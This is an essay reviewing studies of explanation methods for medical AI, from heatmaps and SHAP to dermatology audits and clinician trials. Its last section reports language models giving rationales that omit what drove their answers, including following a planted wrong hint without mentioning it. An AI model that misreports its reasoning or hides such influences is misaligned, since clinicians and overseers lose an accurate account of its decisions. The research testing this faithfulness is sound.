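When the researchers gave a faulty model images with the tag, its heatmaps highlighted the tag. The hand X-ray heatmaps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, where 1 means identical. However, heatmaps from healthy models, which did not rely on the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61. Every heatmap method performed poorly on the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there.

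They then asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned half the groups that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal. Some participants saw heatmaps, some saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, and others saw the results of a concept test. A concept test measures how much the model depends on an idea that the developer defines with example images. The table gives the median ratings.

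| What participants saw | Healthy model, no warning | Healthy model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods worked for people without a warning. The ratings are slightly more favorable to the methods, since the faulty model's rating dropped from 4 to 3 with every kind of explanation. But a 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop a release. Showing influential training images also lowered the rating of the model without the fault just as much. Only people who had both a warning and the concept test clearly rejected the faulty model, and the concept test requires the developer to name the suspected concept in advance. About half of the participants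 had never trained a model, so a hospital vendor's engineers might do better.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanations of faulty and healthy models and concludes, more optimistically, that some methods may reveal unknown faults. Some of Adebayo's own results are compatible with this. On hand X-rays without the tag, three of the four heatmap methods gave only weakly similar maps for the two kinds of model. But a developer who has no healthy version of the model cannot make that comparison.

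### Highlights with no fault behind them

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, February 2026) gives a stronger reason to doubt heatmaps as fault detectors. The researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs. For some networks, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful shortcut. For others it appeared on half of each, and for the rest it did not appear at all. The first group learned the shortcut. Their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer helped to predict the animal, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

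All five attribution methods gave the watermark about twice the average importance of the image, whichever network they explained. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been a real or meaningless clue in training accounted for at most 3%. The heatmaps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, as some did in the tests on scrambled models. When the researchers reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had high values, some methods gave the watermark less importance, although the picture was the same.

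Highlighting the watermark was partly justified, because networks trained without watermarks scored 0.90 on clean images and 0.87 when half the images had one. But the heatmaps also highlighted it for networks trained with it equally often on cats and dogs, which handled it well. A developer who tried to repair one of these networks might make it worse, because it may need to recognise the watermark to ignore it.

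In the COVID-19 case, the heatmaps might have highlighted the side markers even if the models had ignored them, because the markers are bright letters with sharp edges and DeGrave's team used an extension of one of the five methods. The marker swap is therefore much better evidence than the heatmaps. Clark's team tested one type of network on animal photographs, with the methods' default settings, so developers should repeat the experiment on X-rays before assuming that the figures apply there.

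### How data scientists read attribution tools

Readers can misunderstand charts that explain models of tabular patient data, even without an image's bright pixels to distract them. For *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) interviewed six data scientists about the problems they met most often, then planted those problems in a public dataset for predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year. Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and a model. Five used SHAP, and six used a model that is interpretable by design because it adds up a separate curve for each input.

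Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, although the researchers counted any hint of confusion or suspicion. The two that most people noticed could be spotted with little help from the charts. Ten participants recognised that a model trained on data from 1994 might not suit the present, and eight saw that 20 wrongly classified cases were too few to show how to improve it. The other four problems were faults in the data itself, and participants noticed them in only 11 of 44 chances.

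For one of these, the researchers replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, the average, as developers often do when a value is missing. The charts showed a spike at 38, and four people questioned it. Another participant, who didn't, said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". The same thing could happen on a ward if software filled in missing lactate results with the average.

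In a survey of 197 data scientists, no more than 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores on any of the charts meant, and about half did not understand them at all. Some participants saw altered charts in which the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident in the model, but no less willing to release it and no more likely to voice a suspicion. About two-thirds of all participants rated the model favourably for release. Those with more machine learning experience were more cautious.

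Participants who used the readable model read its charts more accurately and with less effort than SHAP users read SHAP's, which supports Rudin's preference for such models. But Kaur and colleagues had no group without a tool, so the study cannot show whether the charts helped people find faults or distracted them. These tools, and how people learn to use them, have also changed in the several years since the study.

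### Audits with generated images and physicians

Since then, researchers have tried to make explanations that people find easier to question. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues studied five skin cancer classifiers, including two smartphone apps. For each classifier, they trained generative models to alter a photograph of a skin lesion just enough to push the output towards benign or malignant. Two dermatologists then compared thousands of the resulting image pairs, in random order and without knowing which image was which, and described any differences in their own words.

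The most common difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. But the classifiers also responded to hair, skin texture and a pink tint in the surrounding skin. To check the tint, the researchers shifted the colour of 20,260 images. Making images pinker moved one classifier's output towards benign, by up to 0.17, and another's towards malignant. A different lamp or camera could therefore change the result. A heatmap would probably not have revealed this, because a tint covers the whole picture.

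The audit found faults that nobody had specified beforehand, which the participants in Adebayo's study mostly failed to do. However, it required ten generative models and a great deal of two dermatologists' time. The researchers could confirm only the colour finding by experiment, because they had no reliable way to change other features, such as a lesion's pigment pattern, in isolation. Darker surrounding skin pushed the classifiers towards malignant, but the researchers could not tell whether the cause was skin tone or lighting. The method also depends on people being able to see and name the differences. The Allen School, the university department where some of the team work, says in *More than skin deep* (2024) that the aim is to prevent failures that could influence medical decisions, but the audit did not go on to repair a classifier and test it on new patients.

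*RoentMod* (2025) comes closer to that step. It describes a generative model that adds a chosen finding to a real chest X-ray and largely preserves the rest. Radiologists checked that the edits were realistic and accurate. If adding one disease changes a classifier's output for an unrelated one, the developer can measure the size of the shortcut and then train on edited images to weaken it. According to the paper, existing interpretability tools can identify shortcuts but cannot measure or weaken them.

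Other research examines the network's internal components. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (October 2026) tries to locate the components of a chest X-ray model that respond to annotations on the image. If switching off a component stops the model from relying on annotations, developers will have better evidence than an explanation that highlights a corner of the image. The work is very new, and its authors knew of no earlier study that had identified such a mechanism in a medical model of this type.

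### Explanations as hypotheses

Defenders of explanation methods can accept most of these results, because they think an explanation only has to suggest a possible fault, which the developer then tests by other means. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) recommends this approach, with researchers treating an explanation of a model as a claim to test rigorously and revise. Both of DeGrave's studies worked this way, one by editing X-rays and the other by shifting colours.

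The reply works well for false alarms when the follow-up test is quick. Suppose heatmaps point to ten suspicious features and only two are real. If the team can edit each feature out of a few hundred images and rerun the model, the eight mistakes may waste an afternoon. They waste far more time if nobody can edit the features separately, or if the only way to check is to collect data from another hospital.

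Explanations help much less with faults they don't show, because developers don't test for faults they haven't thought of. Adebayo's results suggest that explanations work best for people who already suspect a particular fault. One of Kaur's participants said that without a hypothesis it was "hard to evaluate what the tool tells me". The skin cancer audit is the best evidence to the contrary, but it had no comparison group of dermatologists and engineers who looked for faults without the generated images.

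Developers therefore need to run some checks even when the explanations look reassuring. They can compare average images from each source and test whether the scanner or hospital alone predicts the diagnosis. They should also test the model on patients from other hospitals, including some where the suspected shortcut does not hold. Monitoring after release can catch some of the faults that remain.

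## Whether explanations help clinicians decide better

Clinicians on a busy ward can't rerun the model as developers can, and usually have only the display, the patient and a few minutes. For them, an explanation is useful if it helps them make more correct decisions than the model's output alone. Many studies measure something easier, such as whether clinicians like the explanation, and explanations tend to look better on those measures.

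### Satisfaction, understanding, trust and decision quality

Researchers measure satisfaction with questionnaires, which record people's opinions of an explanation. Hoffman and colleagues (2018) proposed several in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, including an Explanation Satisfaction Scale on which people rate how far they agree, for example, that an explanation has enough detail. The System Causability Scale, by Holzinger, Carrington and Müller (2020), has ten statements about whether an explanation gave the reader a usable understanding of causes. Readers rate each statement from 1 to 5, and researchers divide the total by 50, so a doctor who rates every statement 4 gives a score of 0.80.

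Researchers can measure understanding by asking people to predict what the model would output for a slightly different patient, as in the task about the slipped cuff. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations of imaging models. In one, 27 ophthalmologists looked at six kinds of AI output and often overestimated how well they understood them. Many of the other studies asked clinicians only to rate how clear the explanations were.

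Studies usually measure trust with questionnaires too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) found that 57 of 140 studies measured trust, and that 41 of those relied on self-reports. A study of 13 radiologists, described in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, instead used the radiologists' confidence in how they had classified an image as a proxy for trust. But a radiologist can be very confident in a diagnosis because they ignored the software.

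Decision quality is how often clinicians' decisions match a reference such as a biopsy. Any measured improvement depends on the comparison group. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that estimates the risk of complications after surgery and shows the three inputs that contributed most. With the tool, a measure of how well physicians sorted patients into risk groups improved by 12% for kidney injury and 16% for admission to intensive care. Researchers compared these assessments with ones made without the tool, so the risk estimate alone could account for the improvement.

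Trust can rise without decisions improving, as in the imaginary trial described earlier. One item in Hoffman and colleagues' trust questionnaire states that the user can count on the tool to be correct all the time, which no clinician should agree with about any clinical model. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, describe studies in which explanations lowered clinicians' trust when the AI's advice was wrong. They call this desirable, since it may stop clinicians from accepting bad advice, but researchers who counted every rise in trust as a success would record it as a failure.

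### Two rates for appropriate reliance

To find out whether clinicians trust the software at the right moments, researchers can ask for a diagnosis before and after showing the AI's advice. The correct switching rate is how often clinicians change to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI is right. The correct resistance rate is how often they keep their own answer when they were right at first and the AI is wrong. A low switching rate means under-reliance, and a low resistance rate means over-reliance.

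Suppose clinicians judge 100 cases, first with the AI's output only and then, in a comparable set, with an explanation as well.

| First answer | AI | Cases | Finally right, output only | Finally right, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 78 | 80 |

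Accuracy rises from 78 to 80, which would look like a modest success if a paper reported nothing else. Correct switching rises from 50% to 80%, but correct resistance falls from 80% to 40%, so clinicians are half as likely to keep a correct answer when the AI is wrong. They now do no better than the AI alone, which is right in 60 + 20 = 80 cases. If they always switched and resisted correctly, they would reach 90.

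Whether patients benefit overall depends on how much harm each error does. With six errors corrected and four introduced, patients are worse off if each new error is more than 1.5 times as harmful as each corrected one.

The trade also depends on how good the AI is. The explanation adds 0.30 to the switching rate and takes 0.40 off the resistance rate, so with *a* cases where only the AI is right and *b* cases where only the clinician is right,

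change in correct decisions = 0.30*a* − 0.40*b*.

Here that is 6 − 4 = 2. Suppose another hospital has equally skilled clinicians but the AI does worse there, so that *a* is 10 and *b* is 20. If the two rates stay the same, the explanation changes the result by 3 − 8 = −5, so an explanation that helped at the first hospital would do harm at the second.

*Calibrating Reliance* applied a measure of appropriate reliance to more than 300 medical professionals in six diagnostic settings, including knee scans, heart recordings and endoscopy. Participants gave their own opinion before seeing the AI's. The advice raised average accuracy by two percentage points, but appropriate reliance stayed well below 50%, and rejecting good advice was a more common problem than following bad advice. These figures may not carry over to software that shows its answer immediately, because giving an opinion first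 makes clinicians think about the case, which could change how much they rely on the AI.

### Deliberately biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians overrule an AI when its explanation makes no medical sense. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States written cases, with chest X-rays, of patients with sudden breathing failure, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. They randomly assigned 231 participants to see AI predictions alone and 226 to see predictions explained with heatmaps.

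Some predictions came from an ordinary model, and others came from models the researchers had deliberately biased to rely on something irrelevant, such as the patient's age or weight. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the diagnosis, which should have been a strong hint that these models were unreliable.

Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heatmaps. The heatmaps therefore offset about a fifth of the loss, but this could be chance, because the uncertainty interval for the difference was −2.7 to 7.2 points. Even a 7.2-point improvement would leave participants who used the biased models less accurate than without AI.

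This is strong evidence against relying on heatmaps to protect patients from a faulty model, but weaker evidence about other kinds of explanation. Participants could not examine a patient or ask a colleague, so doctors on a real ward might catch more of these errors, though they might catch fewer if they were in a hurry.

### Two melanoma studies

A heatmap may fail because it leaves the doctor to guess which features the model used. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tried to solve this with a model that uses dermatologists' vocabulary. It checks for established warning signs, such as grey patterns or black dots near a lesion's edge, and predicts melanoma if it detects at least two. The display names the signs and outlines where they are.

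In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of melanomas and harmless moles, first alone, then with the model's diagnosis, then with the diagnosis and its explanation. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the diagnosis, and 73.2% with the explanation added. The gain from the diagnosis was clearly real, but the further gain from the explanation could easily be due to chance. The model scored 81% on its test images.

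The explanation raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12% and their trust in the software by about 18%. When the model was wrong, clinicians agreed with it in 67.9% of cases with the explanation, compared with 63% without it. The uncertainty interval for that rise ran from −1.2 to 10.9 points, so the explanation could have had no effect on over-reliance or increased it seriously. The display showed when the model was unsure, but clinicians' average trust was almost the same when the model was confident (6.95) as when it was not (6.96). If trust followed accuracy, it should have been lower when the model was unsure.

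A year later, the same research group got a better result in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). Seventy-six dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with the model's diagnosis and then again with explanations. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, and this time the difference was statistically significant. The gain is less than half an image per dermatologist. Accuracy improved for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

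The researchers suggest three reasons for the difference between the studies. Participants in the second study only had to diagnose, without also rating their confidence and trust. The model was more accurate, at 86.5% on test images from the same sources as its training data. The second study also displayed only the explanation the model was most confident about, while the first displayed all of them, including doubtful ones. All three changed at once, so nobody can tell which mattered, but the third is easy to test and easy for a developer to copy.

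Both studies always showed the explanations last, and the second reused the same images. The second study cites research showing that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. That addresses memory, but practice or a second look could also produce a gain of half an image. Half of the images in the second study were melanomas, while most lesions in a clinic are clearly benign, so the gain there may differ.

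### The brain scan study

Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) recruited 125 participants from ten countries for an experiment on brain bleeds, reported in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, an early version of a study that appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, a summary of the published version, counts 50 radiologists and 75 less specialised doctors and trainees. Each participant read 50 head scans in three separate sessions, in random order, which avoided the problem of order. One session had no AI, one had the AI's prediction, and one had the prediction with annotations on the scan. The AI was right about 80% of the scans.

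The annotations reduced under-reliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that contained a bleed. This is one of the better results for explanations, but part of the benefit may come from showing readers where to look, which could help even if they learn nothing about the model's reasons.

Yesil reports that, compared with no AI, correct advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a right diagnosis by 1.84. For a clinician who is right 80% of the time alone, the odds would rise from 4:1 to about 7.4:1, or 88% accuracy. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the annotations, because it includes the benefit of the prediction itself. It also excludes scans with incorrect advice, where the annotations could have misled someone.

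The study's main conclusion is that rejecting correct advice did more damage than accepting wrong advice. That partly follows from the mix of cases. With 50 scans and an AI that is correct on 80% of them, a reader has 40 chances to reject good advice and only ten to accept bad advice. Someone who rejected 10% of the good advice and accepted 30% of the bad would make four errors by rejecting good advice and three by accepting bad advice, despite being three times as likely to err when the AI was wrong. The conclusion is useful for a hospital whose software is about as accurate as the one in the study. It does not show that doctors are generally too sceptical of AI, and at a hospital where the model performed badly, accepting wrong advice could do more damage.

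### What the reviews count

The results Ud Din and colleagues report initially seem to favor explanations. Of the 33 imaging studies that measured trust explicitly, 24 found that explanations raised it. Of the 34 that measured decisions, 23 found an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm.

The count for decisions overstates the benefit of explanations, because many of the studies compared clinicians who had AI and an explanation with clinicians who had neither. In one of the review's positive examples, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant, and about 31% of the changes surgeons made because of the heatmaps were for the worse.

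Comparing this experiment with the others shows how much of each gain came from the AI's output. The figures are percentages of correct diagnoses, with melanomas and moles weighted equally in the melanoma studies.

| Experiment | No AI | AI output | Output and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, ordinary model | 73.0 | 75.9 | 77.4 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased models | 73.0 | 61.7 | 63.9 |
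| Chanda and colleagues, first melanoma study | 66.2 | 72.3 | 73.2 |
| Chanda and colleagues, second melanoma study | Not tested | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| Neurosurgeons reading brain scans | 82.5 | 87.7 | 88.5 |

The explanation adds between 0.8 and 2.8 points in every row, but the gain is large enough to rule out chance only in the second melanoma study. A small average benefit is therefore plausible. The change from a good model to a biased one is much larger than any of these gains.

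The quality of the studies is another reason for caution. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 as having a low risk of bias. The typical study had ten clinicians, and 33 had ten or fewer. The reviewers automatically rated any study with fewer than ten as high-risk, so their ratings partly reflect sample size. But such small groups are still a weakness, because one participant who dislikes the display can change the result.

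Jackson and colleagues included only studies with at least 30 decision-makers, and their results were less favourable. Of the 13 studies that tested how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that clinicians did worse than with unexplained AI. The two reviews also cover different material, since Jackson's team included written cases and heart recordings as well as images. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies of explanations or displays of the AI's uncertainty. In 38, these helped people to interpret the output or diagnose accurately, and in 22, some formats added mental effort or encouraged over-reliance. Some studies are counted in both groups, because a study can find that one format helps and another harms.

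Few researchers have tested whether explanations protect patients when the AI is wrong. Ud Din and colleagues found six imaging studies that did so explicitly. Two reported a benefit, two reported harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that reported harm, ten clinicians followed the AI 86% of the time on images that researchers had chosen because the AI got them wrong. The two studies that reported a benefit used displays designed to make clinicians think. One display gave evidence for and against a diagnosis, much as in Miller's evaluative AI, and the other showed similar past cases. These two studies had only ten and 16 participants. A much larger experiment, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, found that neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical scores reduced over-reliance. Ud Din and colleagues left it out of their main count because people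 had designed the explanations by hand.

### Expertise

Researchers have studied the clinician's expertise more than any other factor, and the findings conflict. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, nine studies found that AI help improved experts' and non-experts' performance about equally, six found that non-experts gained more, and two found that experts gained more. These results are for AI help in general, not explanations specifically.

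In their first melanoma study, Chanda and colleagues found that clinicians with the most experience of skin microscopy gained the most from explanations. Those who rarely used the technique did best when the AI gave only a diagnosis, and were less accurate when it added an explanation. The second melanoma study found no relationship between experience and the benefit of explanations. However, it measured years in the profession, while the first measured how often clinicians used the technique, and a dermatologist can work for 20 years and seldom use it.

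Other results point the opposite way. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) found gains among doctors who were not specialists in the task (*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*), and the less specialised readers in the brain scan study valued the annotations most. These findings can be reconciled if the effect of explanations also depends on whether the AI is correct. Non-specialists make more mistakes that good advice can correct, so they gain more from an explanation that persuades them to accept it. Specialists are better able to use the explanation to check the advice. Jackson and colleagues describe two studies in which experts were less likely to follow wrong advice, and one in which explanations helped experts but not others when the AI was uncertain. Explanations would then be most dangerous when a junior doctor uses a model that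 is often wrong.

### The AI's accuracy

Because explanations often make advice more persuasive, their effect depends on how often the advice is right. Three studies in the review by Jackson and colleagues found that explained AI was more likely to lower performance when it was wrong, and two found that it made clinicians accept more correct advice. An experiment's average result can therefore depend on how many wrong predictions the researchers included. In 12 of the 45 studies in that review, the researchers simulated the AI and chose all its advice.

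*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a pilot experiment that used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so clinicians who became more willing to accept advice could only improve. The result shows that explanations can reduce under-reliance, but not how they affect over-reliance. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and recommend testing different kinds of AI error.

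### The type of explanation

*Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust* calls explanations of one prediction "local" and explanations of the whole system "global." Prinster and colleagues (2024) compared versions of the two in *Care to Explain?* by asking 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, to read chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The local explanation marked the important region of the patient's image. The global explanation showed a typical example of the condition from other patients' images.

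When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Local explanations also saved time, and physicians trusted them more whether or not the advice was right. So local explanations made physicians more likely to accept correct advice, but no more likely to reject wrong advice. The 2.5-point difference when the advice was wrong is too small to show that global explanations help physicians reject it. The experiment compared the two types of explanation with each other, so it didn't test whether either was better than none.

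Ud Din and colleagues conclude that examples and clinical concepts work better than heatmaps, but the evidence is suggestive and thin. The strongest study of examples randomly assigned 118 participants to counterfactual images or one of two kinds of heatmap. Counterfactuals scored clearly higher, but on satisfaction, trust and understanding rather than decisions, and the participants were not medical experts. For evidence about decisions, the review relies mostly on the two small experiments with thought-provoking displays. On prostate scans, ten radiologists rated heatmaps poorly, while seven did better with an interactive display based on clinical concepts, but these were separate studies.

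More detailed explanations do not reliably help clinicians decide better. In a breast cancer experiment that the review rates as low-risk, 28 clinicians saw displays ranging from a simple confidence score to a marked tumour with further details. As the detail increased, clinicians found the displays harder to understand and made less accurate diagnoses, while their trust did not change.

The most convincing display may be a poor one for finding errors. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of software that judges how far a cancer has spread, radiologists put the most trust in an explanation that followed clinical reasoning, though it took more mental effort. A second explanation let them verify individual lesions, which helped them spot local errors but did not show whether the overall classification made sense. They found a third, more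 abstract format hard to interpret, and their confidence in the AI fell when that format exposed errors in the overall decision. Lower confidence was the right response, but a questionnaire would have ranked that format last.

Predictive models that use patient records have been tested less than imaging models. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, studied a tool that helps decide whether to admit cancer patients who have COVID-19. They gave 23 clinicians five invented cases with only a risk score and recommendation, then five more with SHAP bars and a chart showing where the patient fell among earlier patients. Most found the score display easy to read, and the explanations about as easy. The explanations did not significantly change satisfaction, trust or self-reported understanding.

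Two of the ten cases tested over-reliance on the tool. In each, the patient had a complication of cancer treatment that the tool did not consider, so it wrongly recommended sending them home. Only one of the two cases came with an explanation, so any difference in clinicians' answers could come from the patients' symptoms rather than the explanation. Of the 23 clinicians, 22 wanted to know how uncertain a recommendation was, which the tool did not show, and 20 wanted to know which features contributed to it.

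### Time pressure and familiarity

None of the main experiments above varied how much time clinicians had, but several suggest that explanations take up their attention. In the second melanoma study, eye tracking showed that dermatologists paused their gaze an average of 14.2 times per image when they agreed with an unexplained diagnosis and 16.7 times when they agreed with an explained one. When they disagreed, the averages were 19.6 and 22.7. In the brain scan study, correct advice with annotations saved less than two seconds per scan compared with no AI, a difference that could be chance. A clinician with patients waiting may skip the extra looking and simply be reassured by the explanation.

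In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis, with AI advice that was sometimes unsafe. Ud Din and colleagues report that the physicians did not look more at the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

An explanation might improve clinicians' decisions simply by making them look at a case for longer. Researchers can separate this effect from the value of the reasons by giving some clinicians a false explanation that looks just as detailed. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* tested this in ten cases by shuffling the contributions among the patient's features without telling the doctors. If doctors choose doses equally well with shuffled reasons, the content of the real reasons isn't helping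 them.

Effects seen in a laboratory may also weaken in routine work. Ud Din and colleagues describe an emergency department where 45 physicians received AI predictions with heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Another study, in real clinics at three centres, found a significant improvement, so the setting alone does not determine the result.

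Familiarity could reduce the effect further. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026), 14 Australian intensive-care doctors and nurses discussed an alert that predicts when a patient will deteriorate. They thought explanations mattered most in complex or unfamiliar situations and for building trust at the start, and less as people gained experience and got to know the tool. When they were shown two explanation methods that gave different reasons for the same correct alert, most didn't mind as long as the alert was accurate.

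That attitude is sensible if clinicians check accuracy, but it means they would not notice a false explanation attached to a correct alert. It also suggests that experiments with first-time users measure an explanation's influence when it is strongest. None of the 51 imaging studies followed clinicians for long enough to see whether they learned when to trust the software.

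## When a language model states its own reasons

A programmer can check whether the software that produces a SHAP list follows the method's mathematical definition, but a written rationale has no such definition. A language model produces its reasons the same way it produces its answers, one small piece of text at a time, based on patterns from its training and the text so far. The reasons can therefore read like a colleague's reasoning whether or not they produced the answer.

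Developers often make the model write out its reasoning before its answer, a technique known as chain of thought. Each new piece of text depends on what precedes it, so only reasons written before the answer can influence it. Even these reasons may leave out what mattered. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers looked inside the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it solved sums such as 36 + 59. The network relied partly on something like a lookup table for adding numbers of about that size. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying, but didn't mention the table.

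Medical researchers often treat a model's chain of thought as a true account of its reasoning anyway. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that involved chain of thought. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, the central claims relied on chain of thought to make the model interpretable.

Clinicians also like explanations in prose. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 28 clinical experts to rate explanations of a model that estimates a person's risk of psychosis from an interview. On a five-point scale, a bar chart of the most influential words scored 2.18, and a chart of symptoms with a short written summary scored 4.32. A second language model wrote the summaries from passages that SHAP had picked out, so they were not the model's own reasons. The experts rated only how easy the explanations were to interpret.

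### Changing the findings that a rationale cites

Researchers test whether a written rationale is faithful by changing something in the question and checking whether the answer and the stated reasons change with it. Barez and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful rationale. Changing a stated reason should affect the conclusion, the conclusion should depend only on the stated reasons, and the text should include every important influence. They also prefer the steps to be logically sound but don't require it, because a model can reason badly and describe that reasoning accurately.

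In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to support every step of its reasoning with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

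Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six other models with 150 questions. The models listed the clinical concepts behind each answer, and removing a concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini answered that the baby would have low parathyroid hormone, and named five concepts, including the facial features and the heart defect. Removing the heart defect changed its answer, but removing the facial features did not.

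These low percentages don't prove that the rationales were false. Several findings in the newborn's case point to the same diagnosis, so a paediatrician might also reach it without one of them. Both teams removed one item at a time, which can miss the influence of findings that substitute for each other. The deletion tests on attributions have the same limitation.

A changed answer doesn't prove that the model used the finding either. Bolla and colleagues found that removing a concept changed the answer more often when the model had been wrong (39.8%) than when it had been right (21.2%), and more often when it gave different answers on repeated runs. They suspect that correct answers often come from shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that when a model has low confidence in an answer, the answer may change after any edit, or after none. GPT-4o-mini also changed its answer about the newborn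 when the same question was reworded. Two of the concepts counted as genuine influences in that case, DiGeorge syndrome and low parathyroid hormone, were conclusions rather than findings in the description, so it is unclear what removing them could mean. Researchers need to rerun unchanged questions to measure how often the answer changes by chance.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, examined models' explanations as well as their answers. They edited questions in ways a clinician would notice, such as negating a symptom, reversing its severity or changing the patient's age. When they replaced "acute mountain sickness" with "chronic mountain sickness" in one question, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B still explained the treatment of acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer as before. In 72.9% of cases across 11 open models, the explanation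 did not mention the edit and the answer did not change.

The unchanged answers are mostly not errors, since two clinicians checked 197 edits and thought the original answer was still defensible after 98.5% of them. The omission of edited details from the explanations is more interesting, but it is weaker evidence than its frequency suggests, because a good explanation can leave out an age that makes no difference. The mountain sickness case is still a clear failure, because the text explains a disease the patient doesn't have.

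Xu and colleagues also deleted, reordered or altered steps in the models' reasoning and let the models continue from there. For 11 of 14 models, accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. The open models also typically did about as well when they answered without writing any reasoning. Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it does not drive the answer. Most of the models were small, and the researchers had not stored the reasoning text of the three commercial ones, so the 72.9% figure may not hold for the systems that hospitals are most likely to buy.

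### Planting a misleading hint

The second kind of test adds something to the question that should not decide the answer and checks whether the rationale mentions it. Afolabi and colleagues appended a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to questions where B was wrong. The three models chose the hinted answer 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT's and Gemini's almost never did. When an explanation left out the hint, a doctor would have read a medical argument for option B with no sign of where the answer came from.

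Developers train these models partly to follow hints like this one, since users usually want software to take account of what they tell it. Leaving the hint out of the explanation is harder to defend. But Barez and colleagues relay a warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness, because a rationale that omits the hint may still describe other real influences on the answer.

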